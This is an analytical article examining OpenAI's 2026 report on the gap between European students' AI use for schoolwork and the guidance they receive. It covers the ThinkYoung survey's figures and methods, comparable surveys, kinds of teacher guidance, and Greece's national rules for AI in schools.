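# OpenAI's 2026 report on the AI guidance gap in education and the ThinkYoung survey behind it

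## What OpenAI published and what it argues

The AI guidance gap is the difference between the share of students who use AI for schoolwork and the share who say someone has shown them how. The phrase comes from the title of *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, which OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, posted on its website on 10 November 2026. OpenAI cited a survey of European teenagers in which 79% had used AI for homework or assignments and 47% said someone had shown them how to use it. It concluded that governments should support teachers and make clear to students when and how AI can help them learn.

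Many students began using chatbots at home to draft essays, work through equations or summarise chapters before their schools had written any rules. Teachers now have to decide which assignments allow AI and how to mark the part that a student did alone, and they have little evidence to help them. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), included questions about AI use in its 2025 round. OpenAI's post opens with the debate over AI in schools and names Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education. OpenAI concludes that teachers matter more as AI becomes more capable.

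### Three documents

The post is the shortest of three documents that press coverage has tended to blend. It links to the second, a 21-page report called *Responsible AI in Education*, which OpenAI published with it. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's vice-president for public affairs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Leah Belsky, its vice-president for education, wrote the report's foreword. The 79% and 47% figures come from the third document, a survey report by ThinkYoung, a think tank in Brussels.

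OpenAI's post, its longer report and ThinkYoung's report contain different information. In *OpenAI finds gap between students' AI use and school guidance* (2026), Celia Rowan of the business news site EconoTimes covered only the post and noted that OpenAI had given no survey dates, sample size or geographic coverage. ThinkYoung's report includes all of these. In *IA en educación* (2026), on a Spanish-language technology blog, Blanco treated OpenAI's post and report as a single text and concluded that the company had published no figures on how many teachers use AI or how much time it saves them. OpenAI's longer report does contain figures about teachers, although most are self-reported.

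The most careful reading so far is Park's (2026) Korean summary for a forum of software developers, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*. Park compared the numbers in OpenAI's report with the originals and found that some of ThinkYoung's student figures were missing. These include a comparison between students who get guidance from a teacher and students who do not, a curious omission because it bears more directly on OpenAI's recommendation than the headline gap does.

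### Who ThinkYoung is

ThinkYoung is a non-profit organisation that studies young people and lobbies for their involvement in political decisions. Andrea Gerosa founded it with two friends from university, Azzurra Giorgio and Stefano Benini. Bocconi University's *Andrea Gerosa one entrepreneur three cities* dates the founding to 2007 and quotes Gerosa as saying it began as little more than a website for their articles on youth issues. ThinkYoung gives the date as 2009, by which time it had begun to do research. It now runs surveys, makes documentary films, writes policy proposals and develops educational programmes, and has expanded to Geneva, Madrid, Hong Kong and Nairobi.

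ThinkYoung is also small. Its entry in the On Think Tanks directory of policy institutes, *ThinkYoung AISBL*, lists ten staff in 2025, against an average of 36 for Belgian think tanks, and finances of about $688,000 in 2020, the latest year given. The AI study was large for an organization of this size, involving 5,000 secondary-school students, 600 teachers, and focus groups with students and parents. ThinkYoung presents it as the first of its size in the EMEA region.

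Who commissioned and paid for the survey is not publicly established. Blanco describes the research as ThinkYoung's rather than OpenAI's, which establishes who did the work but not who funded it. ThinkYoung has had links to industry before. Vaccines Europe's *ThinkYoung*, a page on the website of the vaccine makers' trade body, features a coalition of 35 young healthcare professionals that ThinkYoung set up in 2019 to promote vaccination. None of this suggests that OpenAI funded the survey, but there is not yet enough evidence to call it independent of OpenAI either.

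### Education for Countries

The rest of OpenAI's material comes from its own work with governments, mostly through its Education for Countries programme. OpenAI (2026) announced the programme on 21 January in *Introducing OpenAI's Education for Countries*, with eight partners: Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates, and the conference of Italian university rectors. The November report deals mainly with Estonia, Slovakia, Greece and Italy.

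OpenAI supplies its partners with ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT for schools and universities. It includes study mode, a setting meant to lead students through a problem step by step instead of giving them the answer. The company also trains teachers, issues certificates in AI skills and takes part in research on whether students learn more. Teachers usually get the tools first. University students already have access, while secondary-school students start in small pilots that OpenAI plans with local officials.

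In January, OpenAI's reason for all this was a "capability overhang", meaning that AI tools can do far more than people use them for, and it saw schools as a way to close the gap. In November, its concern was instead that students use AI a great deal but have had too little instruction. Both can be true, but OpenAI proposes the same remedy for each, a partnership between a government and OpenAI.

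By May, OpenAI had added Singapore to the programme and reported progress elsewhere in *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries* (OpenAI, 2026). In Jordan, more than a million students had used Siraj, an AI assistant for education, and in Kazakhstan, 44,000 teachers had sent 1.5 million prompts in a month. OpenAI called results like these "concrete signals of positive impact". They are adoption signals, which measure uptake through figures such as accounts opened, prompts sent or users' satisfaction. A country can have high adoption without any learning outcomes, which are measured changes in what students know or can do. According to Park, OpenAI now acknowledges in the November report that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning.

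OpenAI sells the product the report is about. The governments it advises are already its partners or might become customers, and it markets its education products at every level, from single classrooms to whole countries.

### Five priorities for governments

Most of *Responsible AI in Education* consists of five chapters, each on one priority for governments. A chapter gives some background, describes what one or two countries have done and ends with recommendations. In brief, the priorities are:

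1. National learning goals: decide what AI in schools is for and who is responsible, and be open about what the evidence has not yet settled (Estonia, Greece).
2. Educators in the lead: appoint people in the ministry and in each school to take charge, and give teachers protected time and continuing training (Estonia).
3. Local partnerships: write the public purpose into the contract and count the full cost when buying (Slovakia's education ministry and the IT company Aricoma).
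4. Human agency with AI literacy: teach students about AI at the same time as giving them access to it (Malta).
5. Evaluation of learning: have outsiders assess the results, and keep adoption signals apart from learning outcomes (research at Stanford and Bocconi).

A case study of Estonia and some advice for educators and technology companies make up the remainder.

Much of this advice is sensible administration, and a ministry could follow nearly all of it with any supplier's software. But OpenAI focuses more on how to bring AI into schools than on whether a government should do so now or wait. The first chapter opens with a remark by Kristina Kallas, the education minister under whom Estonia launched AI Leap, its national programme for AI in schools: "We knew that not doing anything, that's the worst option." That may well be right for a country whose teenagers already have chatbots on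 their phones, but a government could also act by teaching students about AI, or restricting its use, without giving every student an account.

### The argument in six steps

The argument below is a reconstruction from the post and the report, because OpenAI does not set out its case as a chain of premises.

1. Students already use AI for schoolwork, and fewer of them have learned from anyone how to do it.
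2. Guidance improves how they use it.
3. Teachers can give that guidance if they have support.
4. AI literacy lets students use AI without giving up their own thinking.
5. When students use AI in that way, it supports their learning.
6. Partnerships between governments and AI companies are a sound way to deliver all this and to study it.

OpenAI therefore argues that governments should invest in teachers, tell students plainly what schools expect, and work with companies such as OpenAI to do so.

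Guidance means rules, demonstrations or supervised practice that tell students when and how to use AI for schoolwork. It can be a page in the school handbook or a lesson in which the teacher works through an example. AI literacy is broader. It means understanding how AI systems work and where they fail, and being able to judge what they produce. By independent learning, OpenAI seems to mean that students go on thinking for themselves while they use AI. Here, the term means the knowledge and skill that students still have when the AI is taken away, which is a stricter definition and easier to test.

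The steps call for different kinds of evidence. A good survey can show that students use AI and that fewer have had instruction. It can less easily show that guidance changes what students do, because schools where teachers give guidance may differ from other schools in many other ways. Finding out whether AI helps students learn requires testing their knowledge without the chatbot, since asking students or teachers how they feel about it is not enough.

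The argument for wider access depends on AI helping students learn, but the argument for guidance does not. If AI did nothing for learning, even when used carefully, students would still have it at home, and the argument for guidance might even be stronger because teachers would have a habit to contain. The weaker footing of the access argument matters because equal access to advanced AI tools for everyone is one of three aims that EconoTimes reports for OpenAI's partnerships, along with jointly designed teaching about AI and continuing evaluation.

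The need for good guidance also doesn't establish a need for partnerships with AI companies. A minister might accept everything else on the list and still prefer to train teachers through the country's own universities, buy software from several firms, and leave research to people with no product in schools. OpenAI would have to show that its partnerships work better than these arrangements, but the experience it describes comes from countries that chose to work with it.

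Schleicher, whose work OpenAI refers to at the start, is more guarded than the company. Park points out that the lesson that teachers are becoming more important is OpenAI's own reading of the PISA debate. Schleicher advised teachers and students to use AI with caution until there is more evidence that it reliably improves learning. He also called for clearer guidance and for teacher training, so he and OpenAI agree about much of what schools should do, but they differ on how much to assume about AI's benefits in the meantime.

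OpenAI describes what it has learned so far as early lessons and does not offer a single model for every education system to copy. It says the findings from each country reflect particular circumstances and partnership arrangements, and that readers should interpret them within those limits. In the report, it tries to distinguish what partners attempted, what they reported and what remains uncertain. It also urges governments to arrange independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto.

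OpenAI finds teachers' uptake of AI and the time they report saving encouraging. Its largest concession is that only evaluation over time can show whether students know more, think more independently or remember what they have studied. The report contains no measured learning outcomes. The University of Tartu and Stanford are working with OpenAI and AI Leap on a study in Estonia that might provide them. The study follows more than 20,000 students, and OpenAI has committed to making the findings public.

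## The guidance gap: what the survey measured

ThinkYoung surveyed the 5,000 students, aged 13 to 19, between 14 April and 15 May 2026. It surveyed 500 in each of ten European countries: Austria, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Park took these details from ThinkYoung's report. The 600 teachers answered a separate survey. Blanco says ThinkYoung was interested in family life as well as the classroom, which is presumably why it held focus groups with parents.

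ThinkYoung surveyed students in ten countries, all of them in Europe. Its web page says the research covered 12 countries in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but that total includes Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, where, as Park explains, ThinkYoung questioned only teachers. Blanco repeats the 12 as though it applied to the students. The 79% and the 47% therefore describe European teenagers, even though OpenAI uses them to introduce lessons from its work across all three regions. Slovakia, one of the four countries OpenAI's report covers most, was in neither the student survey nor the teacher survey.

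### What the students reported

Blanco reports that 95% of the students use AI tools in some part of their lives. The 79% who have used AI for homework or assignments are presumably among them, which would leave 16% who use AI but not for schoolwork and 5% who don't use it. Blanco also warns against confusing this figure with the 79% in a 5 November report on Australian universities, which is the share of students who want more chances to use advanced AI tools on real-world projects.

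The 79% figure is a lenient measure of AI use. Park translates it as the share of students who have ever used AI for homework, so a student who once asked a chatbot to explain a formula counts the same as one who hands over every essay. Blanco describes it as the share who use AI for homework, and the present tense suggests a habit. The two wordings would produce different figures in a classroom where every student has tried a chatbot and a third rely on one.

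The 47% is harder to interpret because the sources describe it differently. In Park's table, it is the share of students who have been shown how to use AI for homework. EconoTimes writes "shown how to use AI", without mentioning homework. Blanco writes in one place that somebody showed the students how and in another that they were taught to use the tools. A student who had a general lesson on chatbots that didn't cover homework might say yes to one version and no to another.

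The 47% of students who said somebody had shown them how to use AI could have meant a friend, a parent or an older sister. MadeForMums' *New study finds 77% of teens admit to using AI* covers a British survey in which most teenagers relied on social media to learn how to use these tools. If ThinkYoung's students counted watching a video as being shown, then fewer than 47% learned from a teacher. The headline gap measures only whether somebody has shown students how to use AI. Because 57% told ThinkYoung that their school has clear rules on AI, at least a tenth of the students have some guidance, in the sense used here, although nobody has shown them what to do.

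Reading the questions would clear up most of this, but neither Park's table nor the EconoTimes article quotes them. Park's description of the survey design also omits how ThinkYoung found the students and whether it weighted their answers, counting some more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population. These gaps are in second-hand accounts, so they do not show that ThinkYoung withheld anything. Still, these details belong next to the headline figures, and other companies' surveys have included them. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey of American educators and parents commissioned by IBM, gives the sponsor, month, online method, weighting and margin of error on its opening pages. It also gives the number of people behind each result, which is missing for the 47%.

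### How many students use AI without having been shown how

EconoTimes and Blanco both subtract OpenAI's 47% figure from its 79% figure to get a gap of 32 percentage points. That gap equals the share of students who use AI for schoolwork without having been shown how only if every student who has been shown how also uses AI for schoolwork.

In the survey, 79% of students had used AI for homework and 47% had been shown how. Between 32% and 53% had therefore used it without having been shown how. The exact share can't be calculated because the overlap between the two groups isn't known. The overlap is at most 47%, if everyone who had been shown how had also used AI, and at least 26%, because 79% and 47% add up to 126%.

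The 32-point gap is therefore the smallest possible share of students who use AI for homework without having been shown how. The largest possible share, 53%, would require all of the 21% of students who do not use AI for homework to have been shown how, which is hard to believe. If users and non-users were equally likely to have been shown how, the share would be 53% of 79%, or about 42%. Users have probably had somewhat more instruction, since a teacher who demonstrates a chatbot often then sets a task with it, and that would put the share between 32% and 42%. Schools that teach students about AI mainly to discourage its use would push the share up.

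All this assumes that the 47% is a share of all the students surveyed. Survey designers often ask a follow-up question only of people who answered yes to the previous one, so ThinkYoung may have asked only students who had used AI whether they had been shown how. The table gives the result for each group the 47% could refer to, as a percentage of all the students surveyed.

| Who the 47% refers to | Have been shown how | Use AI for schoolwork without having been shown how |
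|---|---|---|
| All students | 47% | 32% to 53% |
| Students who use AI for anything | about 45% | 34% to 50% |
| Students who have used AI for homework | about 37% | about 42% |

The first row is the most likely, but none of these accounts states the base of the 47% outright. EconoTimes gives the 79% as a share of those surveyed, then reports the 47% without narrowing the group. Park defines the gap as the difference between two shares of students, which makes sense only if both shares have the same base, though people often subtract percentages with different bases.

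OpenAI's broad point holds whichever row is right. At least 32% of the students surveyed have used AI for schoolwork without being shown how, and the real share is probably higher. Among those who have used AI for schoolwork, the first row puts the share between two in five and two in three. If anything, the headline understates the problem OpenAI wants governments to address.

The gap would be a poor target for those governments, though. A country could shrink it without teaching anyone, by discouraging AI until only 47% of students used it for homework. It could also shrink it by giving lessons to students who never use AI. And a country where 40% of students use AI and 8% have been shown how has the same 32-point gap as the survey, although at least four in five of its users haven't been shown how. The share of users who have been shown how is a better measure, and ThinkYoung could calculate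 it from its existing survey answers.

### How precise the figures are

If ThinkYoung had drawn its students at random, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. For all 5,000 students, that is 1.1 points either side of the 79% and 1.4 points either side of the 47%. For the 500 students in a single country, it is roughly 4 points. Two countries would have to differ by about 5 or 6 points before anyone could rule out chance.

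Samples of 500 are large enough to show big national differences, and there probably are some. The European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026) notes that young people's use of generative AI for education varies considerably between EU countries. Estonian students may have had more instruction than others, because AI Leap was in its first school year when ThinkYoung ran the survey. The figures in Park's table combine all ten countries, so they don't show whether this is the case. For the same reason, the 47% is not a result for Austria, Greece or any other single country.

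The teacher figures are less precise. A random sample of 600 teachers would have a margin of error of about 4 points, the same as Morning Consult gives for its sample of 626 American classroom teachers. If ThinkYoung divided its teachers evenly among 12 countries, it surveyed 50 in each, and the margin of error for any one country would be about 14 points.

These margins account only for chance in who was sampled. Think tanks and companies commonly find teenagers through online panels, whose members sign up, often through a parent, to answer questionnaires for small rewards. If ThinkYoung did the same, its students were probably more comfortable online than the average teenager, and so more likely to use AI. A larger sample would not correct this, because 5,000 people from an unrepresentative panel only give a more precise picture of that panel. The effect on the 47% is less clear, since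 keen users may have had more lessons or may have taught themselves.

Recruiting through schools avoids much of this problem but makes the results less precise. Il Sole 24 Ore, the Italian business newspaper, reports that one European study drew its Italian sample of 2,170 students from 135 classes at 100 schools, or about 16 students per class. Classmates have the same teachers, so if one has been shown how to use AI, the others probably have too. Asking all 16 therefore yields less information than asking 16 students from different schools. With even a modest correlation of 0.1 between classmates' answers, the 2,170 students would provide only as much information as about 870 chosen separately. If ThinkYoung recruited this way, its margin of error for the 47% figure in a single country would be nearer 7 percentage points than 4.

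The survey sampled each country equally, so Austria, Estonia, Greece and Sweden supplied 40% of the students despite having only about 8% of the ten countries' population. Unless ThinkYoung corrected for this, 79% is the average of ten national figures and may differ from the share among all teenagers in the ten countries. If AI use were ten points higher in the four small countries than in the six large ones, the average would be about three points too high, which is more than twice the margin of error. Weighting each country by its population would fix this and widen the margin around the 79% only to about 1.4 points.

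These flaws make the second digit of each figure doubtful, but none of them could plausibly reduce 79% to a minority or eliminate the gap between 79% and 47%.

### What other surveys found

The largest recent study for comparison is by the research network EU Kids Online, which examined children's use of generative AI in 2025. EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries and interviewed 244 teenagers in 15. Its "20 European countries" is a combined count, like ThinkYoung's 12, and includes at least seven of the ten countries where ThinkYoung questioned students. Around seven in ten children reported using some form of generative AI, according to the London School of Economics announcement *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026). Lampert and Thiel (2026) report in *He Just Does Everything Right. He's Simply Smart* that 72% of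 13- to 17-year-olds in the same survey had used it in the past month.

That is 23 points below ThinkYoung's 95%. Part of the difference must come from wording, because a student who last used a chatbot more than a month ago could say they use AI but not that they used it in the past month. Age may also contribute, since ThinkYoung included 17- to 19-year-olds, who may use AI more than younger teenagers do and whom the international EU Kids Online survey mostly left out.

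The date matters because young people's use of AI is rising quickly. Lampert and Thiel report that in the JIM study, a yearly German survey of teenagers and media, the share using at least one AI application rose from 62% in 2024 to 91% in 2025. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) covers a US survey by the research organisation RAND in which the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, with most of the growth in middle and high schools. A European survey from 2025 could easily find much lower use than one from spring 2026 without either being wrong.

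Recruitment may explain some of the rest. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Commission initiative on children's online safety, reports an online survey of 500 young people aged 11 to 17 in which 94% used AI chatbots. The survey was conducted in October 2025, the same year as EU Kids Online's, and its participants were younger than ThinkYoung's, yet the result nearly matches ThinkYoung's 95%. Question wording could also explain this, so it is only a hint about online samples.

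The 2026 round of JIM is the closest match on homework. Its researchers questioned 1,200 German-speaking people aged 12 to 19 from 27 May to 6 July, starting less than two weeks after ThinkYoung finished. EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026) reports that 75% of the AI users had used it for homework or learning. Among all those surveyed, that is 75% of 92%, or 69%, which is ten points below ThinkYoung's 79%. Comparing the 75% directly with ThinkYoung's figure would make the gap look like only four points. A German result from ThinkYoung would show whether the two surveys disagree or whether Germany is below the ten-country average.

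British figures differ by about as much. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* cites the National Literacy Trust's finding that 66.5% of 13- to 18-year-olds use AI to support their literacy and learning. The survey that MadeForMums covered found that 77% of 15- to 18-year-olds had used AI to help complete homework. Downe House, a private girls' school in Berkshire, ran that survey of more than 1,000 pupils, and its findings deserve less weight than the others.

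The range is even wider elsewhere. The Brussels Times' *Most students use AI for schoolwork, study shows* (2026) reports that only 7% of secondary students in Flanders told the Flemish Student Union early in 2026 that they never use AI for school assignments, so about 93% do. At the low end, the European Commission cites figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, showing that four in ten people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI for formal education in 2025, though many people that age have left education. The share using generative AI for any purpose was 63.8%, according to the European Youth Forum's *AI is already in Schools. Now What?* (2026), still far below ThinkYoung's 95%.

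Among surveys of secondary-school-age students that asked broadly about schoolwork, results range from about 67% to 93%. ThinkYoung's 79% is well within that range. Even without ThinkYoung, the other surveys are enough to support OpenAI's claim that most European teenagers have used AI for schoolwork.

How often students use AI is much less certain, although a teacher would probably find that more useful to know. Google's *What 7,000 teens in Europe told us about the future of technology* presents a survey of 13- to 18-year-olds in seven countries, six of them also in ThinkYoung's student sample. Four in ten used AI daily or almost daily. In Flanders, half used it for schoolwork several times a week or more, including 20% who did so at least daily.

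The 47% has much less support from other surveys than the 79%. MadeForMums reports that most of the British teenagers in the Downe House survey were not learning about AI in the classroom, which fits a figure below half. Austrian research by EU Kids Online (2026), which combined a survey of 1,987 people aged 9 to 19 with focus groups and interviews, found that young people want clear rules and more media education. Neither result gives the share of students who have been shown how to use AI for schoolwork.

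## Guidance: what it is and whether it changes how students use AI

Rules, demonstrations and supervised practice all count as guidance, but they prepare students for homework in very different ways. Teachers can also redesign assignments so that they show the student's reasoning. This isn't strictly guidance, because a teacher can do it without mentioning AI, but it serves the same purpose.

### Four ways to set a history essay

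Suppose a class of 15-year-olds has to write 1,000 words at home on why the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, collapsed.

Setting a rule is the quickest thing the teacher can do. Education Week (2026) gives examples that range from banning AI to allowing it for finding sources or constructing a counterargument. Under a counterargument rule, a student who blames the Depression would write that case unaided, ask a chatbot for the best argument that the constitution was at fault, and then answer it. The rule makes clear what counts as cheating, but it teaches no skill. A student who may use AI to find sources can obey the rule and still cite a book that doesn't exist. A flat ban is simpler, but some students would lose more from it than others. Education Week (2026) reported in August that American teenagers with formal support plans for a disability are more likely than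 their peers to customise AI tools to their learning needs.

In a demonstration, the teacher puts a chatbot on the classroom screen, asks it for three causes of the collapse with a source for each, and looks up the sources. For homework, students are told to question the chatbot themselves, check each claim against the textbook, and discard any that fail. Many of the 47% of students who told ThinkYoung that somebody had shown them how were presumably thinking of something like this demonstration. As in maths, it is much easier to follow the teacher's worked example than to do the next one alone.

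In supervised practice, students make that next attempt during the lesson. Each student drafts a paragraph by hand, asks the chatbot to criticise it, and notes in the margin which criticisms to accept and why. The teacher walks round to catch anyone who has asked for a new paragraph instead. It is harder for a teacher with 25 students to judge how much help the chatbot is giving the others compared with how much they need. One father told Education Week that he couldn't tell when he watched his son work through a maths problem with ChatGPT.

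In a redesigned assignment, the teacher might ask for the plan and first draft as well as the essay, require two sources the class has read together, and question each student for five minutes on why they ranked the causes as they did. Students have to be ready to defend every paragraph, including any they had help writing. A student who had a chatbot write the essay could still pass by studying it closely enough to argue for it, and a history teacher might not mind that. The drawback is time, since questioning 25 students for five minutes each takes just over two hours.

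### Does guidance halve the handing over of work?

According to Park, 36% of students without guidance from a teacher have AI do an assignment for them, compared with 18% of students with guidance. These figures are ThinkYoung's most relevant evidence, but OpenAI left them out of its report. If guidance caused the difference, teachers could halve the share of unguided students who have AI do their assignments by giving them guidance.

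Park describes the comparison in two inconsistent ways. The table compares two situations, with students having AI do the work either without guidance or with it. The paragraph below it compares two groups, with unguided students handing over whole assignments at twice the rate of guided ones. It is unclear from Park's account whether ThinkYoung compared students who had guidance with students who didn't, or asked all of them what they do in each situation.

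If there were two groups, chance does not explain the 18-point difference between them. Even if one group had only a tenth of the 5,000 students, the margin of error on the difference would be under 5 points for a random sample. But students who get guidance probably differ in other ways. Keener students may pay more attention when a teacher explains the rules, and so be more likely to report having had guidance. Schools with enough time to give guidance may also set homework that is more worth doing.

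An invented example shows how much the guided and unguided groups would have to differ if guidance had no effect. If 10% of keen students and 45% of the others had AI do their assignments, keen students would have to make up 77% of the guided group and only 26% of the unguided group to produce ThinkYoung's figures. Keenness alone is unlikely to make the groups that different.

Reluctance to admit cheating could account for some of the rest. A student whose teacher has just explained that handing in a chatbot's essay is cheating has a reason to deny doing it. Denial would explain the whole difference only if half of the guided students who do it hid it, which seems too many. A mixture of keenness and denial is easier to believe. If the true figure for guided students were 27% because they are keener, and a third of those students concealed it, the survey would record 18%.

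Many students may see no reason to hide their AI use. Only 44% of pupils in a British study of almost 4,000 thought it was cheating to use AI to complete all of their homework, according to Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork*. But guided students are the most likely to have heard that their teacher disagrees. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because teachers may give the most guidance to classes where they have already caught students handing in chatbot essays. This would make guidance look less effective than it is.

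If ThinkYoung instead asked the same students about both situations, each student is compared with themselves, so differences between keen and reluctant students don't matter. But students then have to remember or imagine how they behave, and most can guess that they are expected to say they behave better with guidance. They may also have different assignments in mind, since teachers probably explain more about a major essay than about a routine worksheet, and students may be more willing to give the worksheet to a chatbot anyway. Taken at face value, these answers would mean that at least 18% of all students stop giving their work to a chatbot when a teacher guides them, while another 18% do it even with guidance.

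A US survey suggests that the same student may use AI differently from one assignment to the next. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,017 US teenagers. Of those who use AI, 63% get answers to their schoolwork from it and 77% use it for help without direct answers, its research director reports in *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens* (Zimmermann). At least 40% of the teenagers who use AI therefore do both. Since these students don't always hand their work over to AI, a teacher may be able to influence whether they do so on a given evening.

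In the same survey, Common Sense Media found that 25% of AI users hand in the AI's answer as it is, 31% rewrite it to sound like them, and 35% improve it with what they know. A student who rewrites a chatbot's essay might reasonably answer either yes or no to ThinkYoung's question, depending on what they count as having AI do the assignment.

*AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) describes a University of Southern California study in which most students used tools like ChatGPT as shortcuts unless their professors guided them towards more thoughtful use. This agrees with ThinkYoung's result, but the agreement adds little evidence that guidance itself changes how students use AI if each study compares students who happened to have attentive teachers with students who did not.

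### A trial that would settle it

A fairly small randomised trial could answer the question. Researchers would recruit schools, randomly choose which ones give guidance, and study one class in each. They would randomise schools rather than individual students because classmates would pass on what they had learned. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' behaviour, about 15 schools in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 36% to 18%. Detecting a fall to 27% would take nearly 60 schools in each group.

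The researchers couldn't rely on asking students whether they had cheated. Instead, an examiner who didn't know which schools had given guidance could question students about their Weimar essays and have them answer a related question without AI. Some schools could give only a rule, others a rule and a demonstration, and others supervised practice as well. The results would show which kind of guidance justifies the extra lesson time. The 36% and 18% figures can't show this because they combine all kinds of teacher guidance.

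Two trials planned in England for 2027 will test guidance that comes from settings in the software. The Education Endowment Foundation is recruiting up to 51 schools to compare the guided learning mode of Gemini, Google's chatbot, with usual maths homework support. It is also recruiting up to 63 other schools to compare guided AI, standard AI and no AI in science revision, with an unaided assessment one or two weeks later. Neither trial will show whether guidance from a teacher works, which OpenAI's recommendation depends on.

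OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking*, published in August 2026, describes a randomised experiment that researchers at Bocconi University and the company ran with more than 1,000 students. ChatGPT access and training in causal reasoning improved the students' work in different ways. Other researchers could replace the reasoning training with a lesson in how to use AI and keep much of the same design.

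### How many schools have clear rules

In ThinkYoung's survey, 57% of students said their school has clear rules on AI. The figure measures what students believe, and two students at the same school can give different answers. Some of these rules may also be bans. In the Vodafone Foundation's *AI in European Schools* (2025), a survey of 12- to 17-year-olds in seven countries, 16% said their school prohibited AI outright. A ban is a clear rule, so students could count towards the 57% even if their school doesn't teach anyone to use AI well.

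Teachers in the United States are much less satisfied with their schools' policies. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI. The Index also found that half of schools have no AI policy. If the 6% is a share of all teachers, about 12% of those with a policy find it clear. If it is a share only of teachers with a policy, about 3% of all teachers have a clear one.

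Europe and America may differ, but students and teachers also need different things from guidance. A student mostly needs to know whether a chatbot may write the essay, while a teacher also has to decide what to do about a student who used Grammarly, a writing assistant, to rework every sentence. Goryachev, discussing the Common Sense survey on a personal website, reports that 41% of teenagers use tools of this kind and argues that most schools wrote their policies without deciding whether such tools count as AI. Students can find such a policy clear until they ask about a case it doesn't cover.

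Students who have clear rules can also want more help. Only 15% of the British pupils in the Oxford University Press study said they had been given enough guidance. That is compatible with 57% having clear rules, because a student can know that they are allowed to use AI to help with sources without knowing how to check them.

In *Teens and the AI Future* (2026), a survey of 3,000 American students in grades 7 to 12 by the non-profit Britebound, only about one in five said that most of their teachers encourage them to use AI for schoolwork. Students with more encouragement were more likely to use AI as a learning tool and not just as a way to get answers. The finding gives OpenAI's case some support, but encouragement is different from guidance, since a teacher can urge a class to try ChatGPT without giving any advice on when to stop.

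Britebound's results also show why such comparisons don't prove cause. Education Week reports that Black students, and public school students whose parents have no four-year degree, were more likely to use AI only to get answers. Family background affects which school a student attends, and so which teachers they have. It could also affect how they use AI at home, with or without a teacher's encouragement.

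### Greece's national rules

A rule is the only one of the four approaches that a ministry can issue to every school on the same day. Greece issued one, and OpenAI cites it as an example of a government setting national goals. The joint decision by Sofia Zacharaki, the education minister, and Dimitris Papastergiou, the minister for digital governance and AI, appeared in the government gazette on 12 May 2026. It covers all public secondary schools, in both classroom and distance learning, according to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training.

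*Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στα σχολεία* ("Artificial intelligence in schools", 2026), a Greek-language announcement from Orthodoxia News Agency, sets out the rules in detail. The table shows how the main ones apply to the Weimar essay.

| Subject | Greek rule | What it means for the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary for students and teachers, with no effect on their assessment | A student can decline to use AI and lose no marks |
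| Supervision | A teacher supervises all use | Students practise with the chatbot in class |
| Exams | No AI in written exams or tests unless the teacher has planned a controlled use | Students write an exam essay unaided by default |
| Assignments | AI may not produce the work entirely or to a significant extent | A chatbot may criticise the draft but not write it |
| Sources | No invented references | The student has to check every book in the bibliography |
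| Personal data | No profiling, and no entering of names, marks, photographs or health data | The teacher removes the student's name before asking AI for feedback |
| Marking | No fully automated assessment | The teacher decides the mark |

Schools must also assess privacy risks before they introduce an AI system. One teacher in each school serves as AI coordinator, overseeing its use and answering questions about safety and data. According to Protothema's *Greece introduces, for the first time, a comprehensive framework* (2026), the ban on fully automated assessment protects teachers as well as students.

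OpenAI's account of the decision, as Park relays it, differs from the Greek announcement in three details. OpenAI says that schools can choose whether to participate and that each participating school has a coordinator, while under the announcement individuals choose whether to use AI and every school has a coordinator. OpenAI also says the supervising teachers must have had training. The announcement provides for courses approved by Greece's Institute of Educational Policy, but does not require teachers to take them to supervise a class.

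The rules give a usable answer to most questions about the essay, but the phrase "to a significant extent" is the hardest part to apply. If a chatbot supplies the outline and the student writes every sentence, a strict teacher could say that AI did the thinking, while a lenient one could say that it did none of the writing. The announcement leaves teachers to decide what counts as significant, so two classes in the same school could easily have different standards.

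Supervision is also awkward because students write essays at home. If a teacher must supervise all AI use, a student who asks a chatbot for a counterargument at home either breaks the rules or isn't covered by them. Practising in class instead requires equipment, and 74% of Greek students in the Vodafone Foundation survey lacked sufficient access to devices for using AI at school.

The decision contains little guidance of the other kinds. It calls on teachers to lead students towards creative, responsible and critical use, and requires each school to hold at least one information event a year for students and parents. It leaves teachers to decide whether to give demonstrations or supervise practice.

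Greece offers a chance to find out what rules achieve by themselves. ThinkYoung finished its survey on 15 May, three days after the decision appeared, so nearly all of its Greek students must have answered before it could affect them. If ThinkYoung repeated the survey in 2027, it could see whether more Greek students reported clear rules and fewer had AI do their assignments, and whether either change was larger than in the other nine countries. That would be weaker evidence than a trial but much better than a single survey.

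### Rules that date and homework nobody supervises

One objection to Greece's approach is that rules written once will soon be out of date. For example, a ban on "chatbots" stops making sense once every word processor has the same functions. Tes' *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance* (2026) reports that MPs on the Commons Education Select Committee heard in September that school leaders are already struggling to respond to the rapid growth of AI.

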